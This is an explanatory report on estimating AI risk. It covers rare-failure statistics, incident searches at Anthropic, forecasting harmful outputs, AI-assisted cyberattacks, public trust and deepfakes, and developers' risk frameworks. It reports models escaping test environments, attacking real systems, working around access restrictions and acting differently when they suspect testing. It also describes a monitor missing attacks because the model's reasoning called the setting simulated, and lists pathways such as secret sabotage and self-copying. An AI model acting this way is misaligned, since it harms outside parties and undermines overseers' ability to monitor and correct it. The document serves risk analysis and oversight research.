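In August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluation group METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its July search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, three months before the earliest one it had reported. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including other tests, training environments and logs of AI subagents. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

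Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, a rate about 2,500 times lower than the first. Most of the added transcripts came from work in which such a break-in was far less likely, so they enlarged the denominator and lowered the rate without the models becoming any safer. The smaller denominator is closer to the right one for estimating the risk in cybersecurity tests with internet access.

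The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that finds only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The second stage could also share a weakness with the models under review. When Anthropic tried a different AI monitor on the most serious incident, it flagged about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

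Some harm lay outside Anthropic's records. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute had reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet during its own testing. Counting less severe cases also raises the number of incidents. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases with minimal impact, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee.

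### What zero failures can rule out

A search or test often finds no failures. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
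|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A developer whose model passes 10,000 tests without a failure can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At rates in that range, a billion uses could produce anywhere from zero to 300,000 failures. That may be good enough if a failure means a wrong refund, but it is very little assurance if a failure means help with a weapon, because a single one could be catastrophic.

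The rule also tends to give too low a limit. If the grader notices only half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If the 10,000 tests are really 100 questions asked 100 times each, they may cover the variety of real questions little better than 100 tests would, and the limit for a new question is closer to 3%. Failures can also cluster. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, so millions of clean transcripts from elsewhere are weak evidence about what will happen in the next faulty test environment.

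### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a query produces a harmful answer, rather than testing once whether it does. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 would almost always pass an ordinary test, but it still has a probability of 0.0001. Much of the danger in use comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability is likely to rise as people send more queries.

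Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, describes how such maximums grow. The method converts each query's probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share S of queries that score above ψ falls roughly along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n, which gives

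ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a,

and then convert the score back into a probability.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and it keeps falling by a third:

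| Queries | Chance that the worst one produces harm, each time someone sends it |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of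 about 50, so some misses were very large.

Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a shortcut, because calculating it takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked them for a key ingredient. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power, on multiple-choice questions, and the errors were again smaller than the simpler method's.

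The method has not been tested at the scale that matters most. The experiments extrapolated at most a thousandfold, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and the larger the extrapolation, the more a small error in the slope of the line throws off the estimate. The method also assumes that future queries resemble those in the test, but attackers change their queries when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues suggest running the method continuously on live traffic, which would catch some of these changes.

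### Why failure rates differ between tests and use

A test measures how often a model fails under the test's conditions, but the failure rate in use also depends on how often those conditions arise. Anthropic simulated the setting of its break-ins by giving models a hacking exercise that they can't solve without attacking someone outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. At the 82% rate, a model would take 82 such actions per million real tasks if the situation came up once in 10,000 tasks, but about one per 12 million if it came up once in 10 million. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions occur, and that the automated auditor running the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour.

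Tests can also omit the conditions that cause harm. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, the results can be biased in either direction. Upstox, an Indian brokerage that also publishes news, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 generally behaved better when it suspected a test, though Anthropic did not think this hid important problems. In the simulated hacking exercise, recognition seems to have had the opposite effect, since the model treated something about the situation as fake in every run with severe harm.

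Suppose a model classifies 60% of tests as tests and all real use as real. If it misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 4% of those it classifies as real, its misbehaviour rate is 2.2% in testing and 4% in use. If the two rates are swapped, it misbehaves in 2.8% of tests and 1% of real use. An analyst who knows only that a model recognises some tests can't tell whether to adjust the test result up or down to estimate the rate in use. A model can also classify real use as a test. Claude Mythos 5 kept saying it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems.

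### Did AI cause the rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026?

The most striking recent increase in reported harm is in cyberattacks. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), about attackers who use AI agents to break into systems. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This is the judgement of people who see many incident reports, but "a marked rise" could mean a 30% increase or a fivefold one.

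The number of recorded attacks also depends on how many are detected. The centre called the current attack tools noisy and so easy to detect, and warned that future ones might be quieter. If attackers switched to quieter tools, detected attacks could fall while actual attacks rose. Signs of a hazard can also appear well before the harm does. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but said experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in their exploitation.

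Japan has actual counts. Its Personal Information Protection Commission published the number of reports of unauthorised access to personal data in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026):

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
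| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

Reports per day rose fivefold between September and the first half of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds that there were only 1,256 reports in the whole previous fiscal year.

Part of the jump may come from how incidents are reported to the regulator. When hackers break into a contractor, both the contractor and its clients may report it, so an attack on one firm with 200 clients could produce 201 reports. The table also lists incidents by the date they were reported, and publicity may have led companies to check their systems and find older break-ins. The figures are provisional and leave out sectors such as finance and telecommunications, which report to other agencies.

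More diligent reporting probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Companies would find it hard to keep quiet about a leak affecting a million people, and the daily number of such reports rose about eightfold, though double reporting could inflate that figure too. Leaks also increased in South Korea, where the newspaper *Busan Ilbo* reported in *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어* (2026) that leak reports for the year had more than doubled.

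It is harder to tell how much of the increase is due to AI. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office considers it highly likely that the attackers use AI to study and breach their targets, according to 日本時事新聞's *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い 政府が事業者に注意喚起、低リスクの弱点も組み合わせ侵入か* (2026). *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com article, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. Neither description gives the share of attacks that involve AI.

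Even if we knew what share of attacks involved AI, we would not know the uplift, because some of those attacks would have succeeded without AI. The British centre said that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave typical attackers no capability they couldn't already get. If AI played a part in 40 of 52 attacks a day, but half of those 40 would have happened anyway, AI added 20, although investigators would find AI tools in the logs of all 40.

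A comparison with leaks that hackers don't cause, such as emails sent to the wrong person, would help to distinguish a rise in attacks from a rise in reporting. If reports of misdirected emails also rose by half in October, better reporting would be a plausible reason, and adjusting for it would reduce the fivefold rise in unauthorised access to about 3.3-fold. Investigators could then merge duplicate reports, date each break-in and record which tools the attackers used. This wouldn't show how many attacks would have happened without AI, but it would give risk modellers a measured number of attacks to start from.

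## How can the erosion of public trust be estimated?

Public trust can erode for years without any event that someone would record as an incident, whereas a break-in usually leaves traces that investigators can count. To estimate the erosion, an analyst has to decide whose trust has fallen and in what, whether the fall is a harm, and how much of it AI caused.

### Trust in what?

Trusting something means being willing to rely on it even though it could let you down. Someone might trust an AI system to translate a letter and not trust its developer to keep the letter private, but still trust a regulator to act if the letter leaks. AI can also affect trust in institutions that don't build or regulate it, such as newspapers and election offices, because almost anyone can now use it to fake a news photo or an official's voice. These kinds of trust can move in opposite directions. If a regulator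 fines an AI company for hiding a leak, people may trust the company less and the regulator more.

Survey estimates of public trust in AI depend heavily on the question asked. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Of these, 54% were wary of trusting AI systems, yet 72% accepted their use and 66% used AI regularly. People trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety or its effect on society. Only 43% thought current laws were adequate.

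Small changes in wording matter too. Melbourne Business School's press release *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) describes more than half of people as "unwilling to trust AI". In their results for advanced economies, Gillespie and colleagues describe the same kind of group as "unwilling or unsure", which is a much weaker finding.

A change in the mix of countries surveyed can also create a false trend. In advanced economies 39% of people trusted AI, compared with 57% in emerging ones, and the overall figure was 46%. If a later survey drew half its sample from each group, trust would seem to rise to 48% even if nobody had changed their mind. Gillespie and colleagues use a fixed set of 17 countries for comparisons over time.

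Polls from 2026 suggest a bleak public mood about AI, but they measure different things. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, describes a Pew Research Center poll in which scepticism about AI crossed a symbolic threshold for the first time. According to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), people trust the makers of AI even less than AI itself. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons aren't fans of the big AI companies. In November, YouGov asked Americans how trustworthy they consider the leaders of AI companies (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI*, 2026). An analyst can't join these polls into one trend line, because a person could dislike a company, distrust its chief executive and still rely on its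 chatbot every day.

### When is a fall in trust a harm?

A fall in trust is harmful when people stop relying on something trustworthy. Otherwise it may be a useful correction. Gillespie and colleagues found that two in three employees rely on AI output without evaluating it, and that over half have made mistakes at work because of AI. Many of these people would be better off trusting AI less. When an AI agent gets out of a test environment, it is reasonable to lose some confidence in the developer's ability to contain it. But it is harmful if the same news leads patients to refuse an unrelated and accurate cancer-screening tool.

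With news, researchers can tell the two apart by testing people on stories that they know to be genuine or fake. Suppose a reader sees 900 genuine stories and 100 fake ones, and then hears a warning about AI fakes. The warning could have either of these effects:

| | Before the warning | After: better judgement | After: general suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine stories rejected | 90 | 90 | 117 |
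| Fake stories rejected | 50 | 80 | 53 |
| All stories rejected | 140 | 170 | 170 |
| Mistakes | 140 | 110 | 164 |
| d′ | 1.28 | 2.12 | 1.20 |

In both cases the reader now believes 83% of stories instead of 86%, so a survey that asked only how much news people believe would find the same fall. The last row shows the difference. Psychologists calculate d′ as

d′ = z(share of fakes rejected) − z(share of genuine stories rejected),

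where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the reader can't tell fake from genuine at all.

Warnings about AI disinformation may make people more suspicious of news in general. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video about using AI to create political disinformation. All participants then judged four genuine and four fake news items. The video raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. The effect was similar for genuine and fake items, and participants' ability to tell them apart barely differed (d′ was 0.14 with the video and 0.12 without). The evidence isn't strong, because a separate measure of each person's bias towards answering "fake" did not differ significantly between the groups.

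Practical training seems to work better than a warning. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five kinds of training, including a game and a guide to common signs of fakery, on 1,200 Americans. The training improved people's ability to tell real images from AI fakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in the real ones.

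People can also reject a fake for poor reasons. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on a fake recording of Sudan's army chief that circulated in 2024. Commenters generally distrusted it, but only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. Most people judged the recording by who had shared it and whether it fitted their politics, which would also lead them to reject a genuine recording that embarrassed their own side.

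### What people say and what they do

Behaviour is a useful check on surveys, but it can be just as hard to interpret. Someone may use AI at work because they trust it, or only because they fear falling behind colleagues. In one large field experiment, trust and behaviour moved in opposite directions.

For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In early 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two picture quizzes. In one, readers had to identify which pictures were AI-generated, and they got 28% of the answers right. In the other, they had to identify where the pictures were taken, and they got 88% right.

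The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). It lowered trust in news outlets and social platforms, including the newspaper itself, by 0.05 standard deviations. The abstract of *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* gives a fall of 0.1, but both figures are small. Yet over the next three days, readers who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the other group. Five months later, 1.1 percentage points more of them still subscribed, so about a third fewer had cancelled.

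Campante and colleagues' explanation is that a newspaper becomes more valuable to readers when their trust in the alternatives falls by more than their trust in the newspaper. For example, a reader's trust in the newspaper might fall from 9 to 8 out of 10 while trust in social media posts falls from 5 to 2. This explanation seems plausible, but 94% of the participants already subscribed to a respected newspaper. People who don't trust any outlet might respond to the same quiz by giving up on news.

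The experiment also tested only one exposure, whereas people hear about AI fakes all the time. If each exposure lowers trust by 0.05 standard deviations, people have one exposure a month, and a share r of any loss remains a month later, the total loss eventually settles at 0.05 / (1 − r). That is 0.1 standard deviations if half the loss remains each month, but 1.0, a very large change, if 95% remains. A follow-up survey in February 2026 found no lasting effect on concern about misinformation, which suggests that such effects fade. However, it used a different sample of 1,683 people, and researchers would need to follow the same people through repeated exposures to estimate r properly.

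### The liar's dividend

AI fakes can also help people who never make one, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake. This benefit is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing, then saw a response that the researchers had written for that politician.

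| Claiming that the story is fake, compared with | Support for the politician | Trust in the media |
|---|---|---|
| Saying nothing, after a written report | Up 0.17–0.21 standard deviations | No significant change |
| Saying nothing, after a video | Up 0.14 in one of four tests, otherwise no significant change | No significant change |
| Apologising, after a written report | Up 0.10 | Down 0.12 |
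| A plain denial, after a written report | Up 0.06, not significant | No significant difference |

A false claim made after a written report has a large enough effect to matter in politics. In the first experiment, it reduced the share of people who said they would not support the politician from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Politicians have always been able to deny things, so a plain denial is the natural baseline, and claiming fakery did not work significantly better. The dividend was also most reliable for written reports, which people could fake long before AI. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials themselves may work better now because people know how much misinformation there is, but their experiments can't test this.

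Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much larger effect for video. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American politician slurring words and said to be drunk. Participants rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale when the politician called the clip a deepfake than when the politician apologised. But an apology confirms the accusation, so some of the gap may be a penalty for confessing. Belief that the video was fake accounted for only 0.2 of the 1.2 points.

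The claim had no direct effect on trust in the media in this study either. People who thought the clip was fake did trust the media less, but that could be because distrustful people are quicker to suspect a fake. All these experiments predate today's AI video tools. Awareness of deepfakes was already growing quickly, and the share of people in Schiff and colleagues' samples who had never heard of them fell from 22% in early 2021 to 8% in late 2022. The liar's dividend for video may therefore be larger now.

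### Did the AI escapes of 2026 damage trust?

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that recent incidents "have damaged" public trust in AI. In these incidents, AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The report's summary cites no survey to support the conclusion. The claim is plausible but hard to test, partly because trust may have been falling anyway. A steady decline would also eventually produce a poll result that crosses a threshold for the first time, like Pew's in August.

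Suppose the share of people who trust AI companies was 40% in January, 38% in April and 36% in early July. An AI agent then escapes, and by October the share is 33%. If the earlier trend had continued, the share would have fallen to 34% without the escape, so only one point of the fall can be attributed to it. Simply comparing July with October would overstate the escape's effect by two points.

An ordinary poll can't detect a difference that small. With 1,000 people in each wave, the margin of error on the change between two waves is about 4.2 points. Reducing it to one point would take roughly 17,500 people per wave, and even more to allow for uncertainty about the trend.

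Analysts can deal with the trend by comparing people who were likely to hear about the escape with people who weren't. In this invented example, pollsters recorded in April who follows technology news, then interviewed the same people again:

| Trust AI companies | April | Early July | October | Change since July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow technology news | 42% | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| Don't follow it | 36% | 34% | 32% | −2 points |

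Trust fell by two points in both groups before the escape, so it is reasonable to assume it would have kept falling at the same rate in both without the escape. The estimated effect of the escape is then the extra three-point fall among people who follow the news. If some of the others also heard about the escape, the true effect is larger.

Even this method is hard to apply to 2026, because so many events came close together. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), listed further incidents over the summer from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. By mid-October, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons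 Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) had also described whistleblower testimony, resignations by safety experts and warnings from security officials. People who follow technology news would have heard about all of this, so the three points would measure the combined effect of these events, not the effect of the escapes alone.

Interviews in the days before and after a single announcement would narrow this down. Researchers could also randomly choose who reads about an escape, as in the experiments on fake news. That would isolate the effect of reading about it, but would not show how many people read about escapes or how long the effect lasts.

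### Three Mile Island and the social amplification of risk

The damage an accident does to public trust isn't proportional to the damage it does directly. Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and colleagues explained why in 1988, with a theory they called the social amplification of risk. Journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on news of an accident, and each can make the danger seem larger or smaller. People's reactions then have further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and stricter rules, which can spread from one company to its whole industry, and sometimes to other technologies. The process can also make risks seem smaller, which is one reason ordinary road deaths get so little attention.

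Slovic's main example in *Perception of Risk* (1987) was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The accident killed nobody at the time, and Slovic expected few if any later cancer deaths, so it would be at the bottom of a severity scale based on deaths. Yet it devastated the company that ran the plant, brought expensive new rules for the whole industry and strengthened opposition to nuclear power. Slovic contrasted it with train crashes, which can kill many people but cause little wider disturbance because people feel they understand trains. People take an accident with an unfamiliar technology as a signal that worse may follow.

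Some of this amplification is reasonable. An AI agent that escapes and does little damage still shows that its developer's containment can fail, and the next agent may be more capable. So neither the number of incidents in a database nor the losses they cause will predict the effect on trust very well.

Existing trends can also make it hard to isolate an accident's effect on public trust. Nobody can say exactly how much of the later opposition to nuclear power the Three Mile Island accident caused. American utilities had already cut their orders for new reactors sharply before the accident, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier.

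### An estimate without a chain of steps

The stepwise risk models described earlier are poorly suited to estimating a loss of trust, because it often has no starting event and can reinforce itself. For example, people who distrust newspapers may turn to worse sources that mislead them further. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their model covers diffuse harms like this.

The erosion of public trust also has no natural unit of measurement. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put false information among the five most severe AI risks, but the survey defined its top level of harm to democracy in words, as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have concentrated on harms that were easier to quantify, such as financial loss.

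An analyst can still give a range for something measurable, choose indicators that would show if the range is wrong, and use scenarios for what the numbers don't measure. Suppose a national media regulator wants to know how much AI fakes will reduce people's belief in genuine news over the next two years. Each year it asks 2,000 adults to judge one genuine and one fake item, chosen at random from a large set. People now accept 80% of the genuine items, and that share has been falling by one point a year. If the trend continues, the share will be 78% in two years.

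The lowest reasonable estimate of AI's additional effect is zero, since false claims of fakery had no measurable effect on trust in the media compared with silence. For the upper end, the regulator can use the 16% increase in the odds of rejection from the Canadian experiment, which would lower acceptance from 78% to about 75.4%. Doubling that effect to allow for repeated exposure, which is a guess, gives a loss of about five points. The regulator would therefore forecast that people will accept between 73% and 78% of genuine items. This range covers only what AI adds to the existing trend, some of which may also be due to AI.

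The regulator can apply the range to a specific event. If a genuine flood warning reaches a million people, up to 50,000 more of them might think it fake. The regulator can then use an ordinary event tree to estimate how many would stay at home and how many of those would be hurt. It can't easily use a stepwise model like this to explain why trust falls, but it can include lower trust as an input.

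The regulator also sets trigger levels in advance:

| Indicator | Now | Investigate | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine news items that people accept | 80% | Below 77% | Below 73% |
| Fake news items that people accept | 35% | Above 38% | Above 45% |
| Genuine recordings that public figures dismiss as fake | 5 a year | 10 a year | 20 a year |
| Patients who refuse an accurate AI screening test | 8% | 12% | 20% |

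With 2,000 people in each wave, chance alone will rarely move the first indicator by more than 2.5 points, so a fall of three points is worth investigating. If the indicator fell below 73%, that would mean the forecast was too optimistic. If each of the four indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the alarms are independent, there is a 19% chance of at least one false alarm that year. The regulator should therefore repeat the measurement before it does anything expensive.

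The scenarios cover what could happen outside the range. In one, most people behave like the German newspaper's readers and rely more on the outlets they trust. In another, a genuine recording of election fraud appears two days before a vote, the candidate calls it a deepfake, and nobody can authenticate it in time. This second scenario might hardly affect the yearly test's results, even though it could change who governs the country. The third indicator gives some warning of it. A service that can authenticate recordings within hours would help in both scenarios.

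The regulator should also be prepared to lower its estimate if people still accept 80% of genuine items but fewer of the fakes. Their judgement has then improved, even if they tell pollsters that they trust the news less.

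## How do developers estimate the risk of their own systems and decide that it is acceptable?

Like the media regulator in that example, the companies that build the most capable AI models decide in advance what will make them act. But their triggers are mostly based on what a model can do, and the companies seldom publish a figure for how much harm they expect.

### Capability thresholds in place of risk

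A developer may decide that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can guide a science student through making a chemical weapon. That level of ability is called a capability threshold. If tests suggest that a new model has reached it, the developer adds the safeguards it chose for that threshold, such as filters on dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. Staff then judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, and managers decide whether to go ahead.

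GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy required specific safeguards at each capability level, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

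Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for a "strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and the company must explain why the benefits justify the risk. The policy doesn't set a level of risk above which a model can't be released.

The main attraction of this approach is that a developer can test a capability more easily than it can estimate a risk. But much depends on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to be AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. According to TNW, it is now AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, and Anthropic says that its models may give significant help but don't meet the new definition. The new wording is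 more specific and may describe the danger better. Still, a company is less constrained when it can change a threshold as its models approach it than when a regulator sets the threshold.

### Where the frameworks state a likelihood or a severity

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with those of OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework, April 2025) and Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025).

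| Developer | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For new kinds of weapons, consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19; otherwise general terms such as "catastrophic" | "Significantly more likely", with no figure |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No figure |
| Google DeepMind | Harm at "severe scale" | "Additional expected harm", with no figure |

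OpenAI describes severity most clearly, and Google DeepMind's "expected harm" comes closest to combining severity with likelihood. None of the three gives a probability, so a reader can't tell from these documents whether a developer would accept a 1-in-100 chance of the harm it describes or only a 1-in-a-million chance.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number, but it measures the speed of AI progress rather than harm. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. Reviewers can still dispute whether models have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold when the company said they hadn't.

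### How Anthropic breaks down the risk from misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its section on misalignment is the most formal. The blogger thezvi quotes its definition in *Anthropic Risk Report*, under which a model's processing is misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, which excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic concentrates on eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model secretly sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

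The company divides the risk along these pathways into three parts. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment that is severe may be pervasive, meaning that it would show up across many situations, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears only in conditions that testing could miss. The total is the sum of the three parts, and each part is a product:

risk = P × H × U,

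where P is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, H is the catastrophic harm to expect if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic fills in these factors with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | "Low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No rating | "Somewhat likely" |
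| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Rated together with harm | "Low" | "Likely" |

Two further claims cover the risks left out of the sum: that the eight pathways are a sufficient list, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

The "very unlikely" in the second row combines four weaker judgements. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained these models, and "unlikely" given its tests of their behaviour. Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability and each reason halves the odds. Four independent reasons would lower the probability to about 1.5%, but four versions of the same reason would lower it only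 to about 11%.

The four reasons all assume the first claim in Anthropic's argument, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". This means they probably can't plan and act against the company's wishes without leaving signs that its tests and monitoring would pick up. If they can, a clean record with earlier models and good test results are both much weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim fails, many of its other claims would too. Thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that most of the support comes from tests, in which a model with such abilities might behave differently.

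### What people understand by "unlikely"

In 1951, American intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, later recalled that a State Department official asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

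Intelligence agencies now use fixed scales, and so does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC):

| Term | US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very (or highly) unlikely | 5–20% | 10–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |

A published scale defining probability terms helps less than one might hope. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people reading sentences from IPCC reports took the extreme terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numbers next to the words in every sentence works better.

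The scales also differ. The IPCC would call a 3% chance "very unlikely", while American intelligence would call it "remote" and use "very unlikely" only for higher probabilities. These scales were designed for questions such as whether a war will start, so they don't have separate words for 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, although the difference is decisive when the harm is a catastrophe. Thezvi knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium" risk in Anthropic's report, and therefore calls the conclusion "kind of vibey".

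### Multiplying words

The second row of Anthropic's table shows how much the definitions matter. Anthropic gives no figure for the chance that severe pervasive misalignment would cause a catastrophe if it existed and nobody stopped it, so this example assumes 10%. A reader who uses the American scale would take "very unlikely" to mean a 5–20% chance that such misalignment exists. If "somewhat likely" to be prevented means 55–80%, the chance that the harm is not prevented is 20–45%. The overall chance of a catastrophe is then between 5% × 10% × 20% = 0.1% and 20% × 10% × 45% = 0.9%.

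A second reader, used to engineering standards, takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000 and assumes that safeguards would stop 90% of the harm. This reader gets 0.1% × 10% × 10% = 0.001%. Both readers accept everything Anthropic wrote, but their estimates differ by a factor of 100 to 900.

Safeguards that are "likely" to work also sound more reassuring than they are. On the American scale, they cut the risk by a factor of about two to five. To cut it a hundredfold, they would have to work 99% of the time, which is the top of the "almost certain" range.

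Verbal probabilities are as hard to add as they are to multiply. If each of eight independent pathways had a 5% chance, the lowest that counts as "very unlikely" on the American scale, the chance of at least one occurring would be 34%, which counts as "unlikely". The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the pathways may share causes.

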